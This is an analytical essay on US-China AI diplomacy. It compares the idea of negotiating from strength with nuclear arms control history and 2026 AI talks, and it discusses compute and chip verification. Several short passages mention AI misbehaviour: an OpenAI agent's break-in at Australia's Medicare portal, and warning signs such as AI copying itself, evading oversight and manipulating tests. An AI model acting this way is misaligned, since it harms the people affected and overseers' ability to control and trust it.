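In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for controlling atomic energy. According to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the American proposal it was based on would have given an international authority a worldwide monopoly over most major areas of atomic energy. Baruch added automatic punishments for violators and said no country could veto them.

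The order of the steps favored the United States. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States would guarantee to eliminate its bombs once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build one. The Soviet Union wanted the ban on atomic weapons to come first. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development, adds that Soviet negotiators thought fair talks were impossible while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others.

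Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan that December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented its adoption.

Better terms might not have helped. Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's archive, quotes Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet counterproposal. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood President Truman would not give up American ones. In the formula above, Stalin's *p* was close to 1 and his *t* close to 0.

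The archive also gives reason to be cautious about public statements. In October 1946, a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his country looked weak because it seemed to oppose inspections. About two weeks later, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, while his bomb program continued.

An advocate of negotiating from strength can answer that the American lead was never decisive. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, while the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe. This is a good reason not to treat the Baruch Plan as a complete test. Still, the Americans had a clear lead of several years in the most powerful weapon in the world, and that lead made the Soviet Union hurry to catch up.

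*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) begins its history of proposals for international control with the physicist Niels Bohr, who was urging it by July 1944, a year before the first atomic test. Bohr wanted to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready, but Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea. Nobody knows whether Stalin would have responded differently to an earlier approach, and he already had spies inside the American project.

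### Waiting for more strength

In 1950, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson argued that the West had to create "situations of strength" to deal with the Soviet Union. The political scientist Coral Bell examined the results in *Negotiation from Strength* (1962). The Kirkus review of the book quotes her judgment that the West's negotiating position was "much inferior" in 1960 to what it had been in 1950.

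Stockpile estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen help explain why. In 1950 the United States had about 300 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about five. By 1960 the United States had more than 18,000, but the Soviet Union had about 1,600, enough to destroy most American cities. The American lead in warheads had grown, but it gave the United States less leverage in negotiations.

According to the same review, Bell thought the policy was popular in the United States because it combined the hope of compromise with the idea of diplomacy as war by other means. People who disagreed about whether to make a deal could therefore agree to build more weapons first. "Negotiate after winning" could have the same appeal in AI policy, and people can support it without saying how large a lead would be enough.

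Other critics doubt that either strength or patience will produce useful treaties. An occasional paper from NIPP (2026), an American think tank that favors strong nuclear forces, argues that hostile states won't limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. It also says Washington tends to keep following agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, it counts against both early deals with China and Aschenbrenner's later one. China would surely consider superintelligence critical, and an American government reluctant to accuse others of cheating would be bad at enforcing the later deal.

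### Why the 1964 freeze failed and the 1972 limits succeeded

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles and bombers at existing numbers. This would have locked in a large American advantage, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit missile launchers and missile defenses. By then the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles, while the United States had more warheads and bombers.

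States still sought advantage after reaching parity. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control: disarmament, stability and advantage. It uses President Nixon's negotiation of the 1972 treaty on missile defenses to show that one agreement can serve all three. Even a leading state that sincerely wants safety may therefore seek terms that keep its rival behind, and the rival will expect this.

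But satellites had also improved since 1964, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this made the difference. The freeze would have required inspectors on the ground, but by 1972 each country could count the other's missile silos from space. This explanation is hard to separate from parity, because the Soviet Union caught up during the same years.

### Inspections and secrets

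Coe and Vaynman's theory addresses why arms control agreements are rare. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to build fewer weapons. Each state could let inspectors in to prove that it was complying.

Their explanation is that an agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but the same inspections may show an enemy where to attack. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

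A simplified version of their model shows why fast technologies are harder to limit. Suppose a secret project has a chance *q* of succeeding in any month, and the other side has a chance τ of discovering it if it has not yet succeeded. Let *S* be what the two sides together save by keeping the agreement, and *G* what the cheater gains from success compared with being caught and punished. If cheating itself costs little, the agreement can hold only when

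τ ≥ *q*(*G*/*S* − 1)/(1 − *q*).

Suppose *G* is eight times *S*. If a secret project would take 50 months on average, the other side needs a 14 percent chance of discovering it each month. The required chance rises to 37 percent if the project would take 20 months, and to 78 percent if it would take ten.

The temptation to cheat is not enough to rule out an AI treaty, even though these figures seem to support Aschenbrenner's fear of breakout. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting cheating was. With perfect monitoring, a cheater could do no better than if it armed openly without an agreement, and both sides would save money by not arming. What else the inspectors would learn matters just as much as the temptation to cheat.

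The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can reduce this problem. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they couldn't accept such inspections at their own factories either. They later designed a sensor that could identify a banned missile at the gate of one Soviet factory without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders also concluded that their generals were using secrecy mostly to hide incompetence.

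Supporters of negotiating from strength like this case for another reason. The Soviet Union deployed its SS-20 missiles first, and NATO responded by deploying American missiles in Europe from 1983. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks, returned in 1985, and eventually destroyed 1,846 missiles, while the United States destroyed 846. The American deployment probably helped, but it did so by ending a Soviet advantage, so the case is evidence for matching a rival before negotiating rather than for defeating one.

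### When the stronger side sets the terms

Iraq after the Gulf War is closer to what Aschenbrenner has in mind. The United States had overwhelming military superiority and wanted Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. Iraq had suspended them by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003.

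Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein resisted weapons inspections to protect himself rather than hidden weapons. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to visit his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but the visits could reveal how his guards protected him. The agency that had hidden Iraq's weapons programs also ran his personal security. American officials mostly read his resistance as proof that he had something to hide.

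The case suggests that a decisive lead can make inspections harder to accept. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union could still destroy each other, so letting inspectors into one factory made little difference to either side's security. Saddam Hussein had no comparable protection, and the Chinese government would have none either if American AI made its nuclear deterrent useless.

A victor can sometimes force inspections on a defeated enemy. After the First World War, Allied inspectors closely supervised Germany's disarmament, and French and British officials believed the supervision worked. The Allies withdrew the inspectors during the 1920s, and Germany rearmed openly in the 1930s. But Germany accepted inspectors after losing a war, and safe racing is supposed to avoid war.

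China would want to know that American superintelligence was not secretly working to overthrow the Chinese government. To check, it would need access to the most valuable and secret system in the United States. If the United States had already won, it would have little reason to allow that, just as the Allies did not let Germany inspect them.

### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a different bargain

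Aschenbrenner and O'Keefe both find nuclear nonproliferation encouraging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and promised the others help with peaceful nuclear technology. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The other four are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which left.

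This is good evidence that powerful states can trade technology for restraint. But most of the countries that gave something up were not competing with the United States for world leadership, and many relied on it for protection. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the United States and the Soviet Union used Cold War arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. That would help explain why the Soviet Union co-sponsored the treaty.

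The *Chips for Peace* proposal could probably attract many countries that have no hope of building frontier AI. Cheap access to good models would be worth more to them than an independent project that would likely fail. The same offer is worth less to China, which is much closer to the frontier. If a nonproliferation system for AI were modeled closely on the nuclear one, China would help run it.

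### What carries over to AI?

The American lead in AI is six to nine months, much shorter than the leads in these cases. The talks that produced the 1972 limits lasted 30 months, and those on intermediate-range missiles took about seven years, including a break. A leader that wanted to negotiate from strength would therefore have to start talks long before its victory was certain, or keep racing during them. The Washington naval conference finished in under three months, but its treaty needed no inspectors because large warships took years to build and spies could easily count them.

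AI also seems more like the aircraft of the 1930s than like battleships. Governments between the world wars failed to limit air forces, partly because factories that made airliners could quickly switch to making bombers. A data center can switch even faster from serving customers to training a dangerous system.

The lead itself is also hard to observe. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assume that any AI lead will be too short to reshape the international order, and that nobody will be sure how large it is or how long it will last. This uncertainty can prevent a settlement. Suppose the United States thinks China has a 5 percent chance of catching up and offers a settlement worth 15 percent. If China puts its own chances at 30 percent, it will refuse even if it trusts the United States completely. The United States could prove its strength by demonstrating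 a secret model, but that might reveal something that helps China catch up.

Chips give the United States a kind of leverage it did not have with the atomic bomb. It could let China rent computing power and withdraw access if China broke the rules, whereas it could not take back nuclear knowledge. Huawei's low output makes this threat serious for now. But a threat to withhold chips helps in negotiations only if China can get them by cooperating. The more chips China makes for itself, the less the United States has to offer.

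China has been behind in a dangerous technology before, nuclear weapons, and its government's statements from that time are not encouraging. When it tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, it said it wanted to break the nuclear powers' monopoly. It condemned the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and joined only in 1992, as one of the five recognized nuclear powers. In July 2020, when Washington wanted China to join arms talks with Russia, the Chinese diplomat Fu Cong said China would gladly take part as soon as the United States came down to China's level. The United States had about 18 times as many warheads then, and China has since roughly doubled its arsenal.

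Chinese experts recognize the American lead in AI. Anthropic quotes a cybersecurity analyst in China who wrote, after seeing what Claude Mythos Preview could do, that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. Xi agreed in September 2026 to regular talks on AI even though China was behind. But talks require China to give up very little, and its nuclear history suggests that it would want to narrow the gap before accepting limits on what it can build.

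## Could the United States and China cooperate before either has won?

In December 2026, the United States and China were holding talks on AI and had agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had promised to slow down. This cooperation was more modest than the grand treaty that advocates of racing often compare racing with, which nobody has negotiated. A state can hold talks and share warnings while it keeps racing. It is much less certain that the two could agree to limit the speed of development, and the United States would need such limits if its lead turned out to be too short for alignment.

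### Five kinds of cooperation

The table lists five kinds of cooperation, starting with the least demanding.

| Kind | What each side gives up | What the other side must check | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Some methods that might also improve a rival's AI | Nothing | Researchers publish some of it |
| Warning of incidents | Embarrassing facts and perhaps clues about capability | Whether a warning is true | Agreed in September, few details public |
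| Keeping dangerous models from third parties | Some freedom to publish or sell models | Whether labs guard their models | Discussed since May, no public commitment |
| Common testing standards | Some control over what counts as safe | Whether labs really ran the tests | The US expects to exchange testing methods |
| Verified limits on speed | Part of the pace of development | Chips, data centers and what runs on them | No commitment |

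American experts disagree about how far the talks should go. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a regular exchange in which technical experts from each country would explain how it tests models and limits their risks. Neither country would withhold information to win concessions. Two people it quotes want to go further. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests that the governments define red lines for matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and military escalation. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly.

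McGuire also wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, and he doesn't think these controls would rule out cooperation on safety. A government can therefore want both a large lead and an early agreement.

### What a confident leader would still want

Even a government that was sure of winning would have a reason to make its rival's AI safer. Suppose American AI has a 5 percent chance of failing catastrophically, Chinese AI has a 30 percent chance, and the United States can contain half of the Chinese failures. If the risks are independent, the total risk to the United States is about 19 percent. Lowering the Chinese figure from 30 to 25 percent would reduce the total to about 17 percent. Halving the risk from American AI would have roughly the same effect.

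Sharing safety research would probably shrink the leader's lead only slightly. In Gan's model of competing labs, a racing lab uses half of its computing power for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. If American researchers gave a Chinese lab everything its own safety research would have discovered, the lab could move that 5 percent to capability research. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the lab would work about 5 percent faster and gain less than three weeks a year. If it kept doing its own safety research, it would gain no speed and would have safer systems.

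There is a Cold War precedent. In 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, gave a public speech about American efforts to prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, including coded locks, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to take similar precautions. Such locks don't improve a missile's performance, but AI safety methods are sometimes harder to separate from capability. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and it also helped turn language models into a successful product.

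*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether working together on a subject could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm. It concludes that shared protocols and ways of verifying what AI developers are doing may be suitable areas for cooperation. Joint work on verification is especially useful because neither government is likely to trust an inspection tool that only the other built.

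Warnings of incidents also require little sacrifice. In 1986 the Soviet Union did not publicly admit the Chernobyl nuclear accident until a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. A warning about an escaped AI system could give the other country time to protect its computers and could keep its government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The leading country might have to reveal an embarrassing failure, but it would not have to slow down.

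A warning system can pass on only what a developer has noticed, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record its agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal. Even if OpenAI had recorded it sooner, a warning channel between Washington and Beijing would not have alerted Australia.

Keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists would suit the leader, but China would have to give up more. Most leading Chinese labs publish their models' weights, which has helped them win users around the world. MacCarthy and Schonander think China would see pressure to stop as an attempt to hold back its AI industry. They suggest the two countries instead work on making open models harder to misuse, which is an unsolved technical problem. The United States could not easily demand more, since its own AI Action Plan encourages open models.

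Common tests would help a confident leader judge how dangerous its rival's systems are. American government testers can already examine Chinese models whose weights are public, but not those that labs keep private. Sharing test questions is risky because a good test of whether AI can help build a biological weapon may contain useful information about building one, and a lab that knows the questions can train its model to pass. The two countries could compare methods and general results without exchanging the most sensitive questions.

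A leader certain it had enough time to align its AI would not want limits on speed. But if alignment takes longer than its lead, as Amodei's estimate implies, the leader gains from a shared slowdown even if it would win a race, because it could do the extra safety work without being overtaken.

### What inspectors could check

Aschenbrenner's main objection to a treaty was breakout, the risk of which depends on how well each country can monitor the other. Advanced AI needs many specialized chips, which come from a few factories, and large data centers are hard to hide. Inspectors could therefore count chips at the factory, track them to data centers, and check that each site's power use matched its declared equipment.

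Outside observation alone is imprecise. The high end of Epoch AI's estimate for the Horinger data center was about four times the low end. Inspectors who could enter the buildings would know much more, but they would also have to find out what the chips were being used for.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the records. They would not need to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors checked *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one of them would be

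1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If only 1 percent of the chips took part, checking 300 would give a 95 percent chance of catching the run, whether the country had a hundred thousand chips or ten million. But this works only for chips the inspectors know about, so Shavit's plan also requires governments to track chip sales. Tracking would be easier for chips made in Taiwan than for those China makes for itself.

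A hidden data center would matter less under a slowdown than under a complete pause. If both countries agreed to develop AI at half speed, each would use a quarter of its computing power for capability research, under Gan's square-root assumption. If one country secretly used another tenth of its total computing power, its speed would rise from 50 to about 59 percent of full speed, and each year it would gain just over a month of full-speed progress on its rival. If both had agreed to stop completely, secretly using a tenth would let it develop AI at about 32 percent of full speed and gain almost four months a year.

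With a lead of eight months, the United States could notice such cheating late and still be ahead. Late detection would be riskier for China. If Parrack is right that the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, a hidden tenth of the American total would nearly equal all of China's. China would therefore need to inspect the United States more strictly than the United States would need to inspect China, although discussions in Washington usually focus on how to catch China cheating.

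Inspectors who count chips would miss a better training method, which might exist only in a few researchers' heads and could let a small, hidden cluster do the work of a large one. Model weights are also easy to copy and hide, and a lab can improve a finished model with much less computing power than it took to train. Limits based on chips would become less reliable the longer they lasted, and governments would have to keep tightening them or find another measure. They could supplement chip counts with interviews, evaluators inside the labs and protection for whistleblowers, but each of these would show a rival more of what a lab knows.

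### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The Biden administration and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House, who now works for Anthropic, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

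That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was not a treaty, and neither leader made his promise conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the two sides had to negotiate only when and how to announce it. The understanding shows that the rivals can agree on something both already want, but it is poor evidence that they could agree on something that required sacrifices. It also gave neither side a way to check what the other's command systems do.

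Cooperation on AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the two governments would hold talks. Bessent said they would work out a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors." A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Mythos could find unknown flaws in software. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for restarting the talks.

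On July 28, more than 1,100 people working at AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. The request was more limited than a demand to stop, and it addressed the main gap in any agreement on speed, the lack of a complete, tested system for verifying it. In September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to take up the subject in their talks.

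Chinese and US teams discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). These were the first such talks since Trump returned to office. After the summit, the governments published almost identical statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. Both announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, another round in the autumn, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two countries would speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts considered these steps important because the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

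Trump seemed to reject the whole idea the next day. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (Al Jazeera, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes," and that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI. Three days later he signed the voluntary White House Accord with American companies.

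His rule makes sense for research that improves capability, but it is a bad reason to refuse to give warnings or exchange safety methods, since these give away little of the lead. His own administration did not apply the rule that broadly. In a November 10 speech reported by The Straits Times, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He described the dialogue partly as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems."

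A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found still no public details about who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. Those details matter because if an American official received a warning at night that a Chinese AI agent had escaped, someone would need the authority to tell power companies and hospitals what to look for.

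Reports of the Shenzhen summit on November 19 differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes, so any agreement was probably only in principle. BigGo Finance also reports that the leaders talked about superintelligence without discussing what the word meant.

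Bessent's statement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or merely that an officer switches the system on. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What China has proposed

China's official proposals are mostly about who makes the rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for equal rights to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups of countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. According to Asia Times (2026), Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a Shanghai conference a year later, and China formed AI partnerships there with 28 countries,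 mostly in the Global South.

These plans would give China more influence and require little of it. They do not include inspections of Chinese labs or limits on what the labs may build. Xi's repeated statements that AI must stay under human control are closer to the concerns of Western safety researchers, but they are just as general as the plans.

A November 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, argued more specifically that the most advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control. It said an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, might threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. This is good evidence that the idea has become acceptable in the party, but not that Chinese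 leaders would accept burdensome limits to prevent such a disaster.

### Doubts about Beijing and Washington

People who distrust China can point out that a country that is behind gains from a slowdown, especially if it doesn't comply. They can also point to China's record. In 2015 Xi promised President Obama that China would not hack companies to steal trade secrets, and American officials later accused China of breaking that promise. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart, so a channel for AI incidents might also go unanswered in a crisis. China also suspended arms control talks in 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

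People who distrust the United States can cite as much evidence. Washington tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen summit, and Trump has said he wants to stay ahead. In 2024 the United States and its partners founded an international network of AI safety institutes without China. Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, and Anthropic was helping roughly 150 organizations defend against such models, none of them Chinese. An American promise may also last only until a new president takes office, as Biden's order on AI did.

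The way the governments organized the talks gives both groups more reason for doubt. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators have been coordinating the AI dialogue, and it will probably lean toward trade issues such as export controls. Trade teams meet often and know each other, which helps keep the talks going. But an American negotiator might offer chips in exchange for safety promises, or a Chinese one might withhold safety cooperation to get chips. For this reason, MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep trade and AI safety separate.

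Each government has also suspected that calls to slow down were a trick by the other. Trump described fears of AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up, while Chinese state media dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering to keep America ahead. These accusations conflict over which country a slowdown would help. A slowdown that bound only one country would help the other, so the underlying disagreement is about whether both would comply.

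Speeches will not show whether a government is sincere, because one that planned to cheat could also praise human control of AI. But such a government would be much less willing than a sincere one to let foreign inspectors into its data centers. As of December 2026, neither country had publicly offered to let them in.

### A pact that needs no trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that an agreement can work even without trust. Wagman, a Harvard fellow, used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. She doesn't expect the two countries to agree on privacy, censorship or military AI. But neither would benefit from AI that copies itself, evades oversight, speeds up the development of its own successors or helps someone cause a biological catastrophe.

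She would have the two countries agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. These could include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, increasingly clever attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in the use of chips. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause certain kinds of development. This requires less of a government that doubts the danger, because the government gives up nothing unless the warning signs appear.

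The governments would have to set these triggers early. Suppose the relevant ability doubles every 3.6 months, like the time horizons METR measures. A trigger set at half the dangerous level would give 3.6 months of warning. If the two countries needed six months to confirm the evidence and stop, they would have to set the trigger at less than a third of the dangerous level. An AI system at that point might look harmless and be making its owners a lot of money, which would tempt the owners to dispute the evidence.

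Some of Wagman's signs are also much easier to see than others. A rival might notice new data centers, but only someone inside a lab could tell how much of its research AI was doing. Amodei's proposal to put independent evaluators inside labs would help, although Wagman points out that it solves the problem only within a company. To solve it between rivals, the evaluators would also have to report to the other country, or to an international body that both accepted.

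Wagman accepts that verification can't be perfect, but she wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and punished severely enough, that complying is in each country's own interest. To fight money laundering, for example, an international task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat money from those countries with suspicion. This puts real pressure on small economies, but it would be much harder to use against the United States or China. The most credible penalty either could impose on the other would be to resume racing. That threat would deter cheating only if each side could discover a secret project before the project had gained too large a lead.
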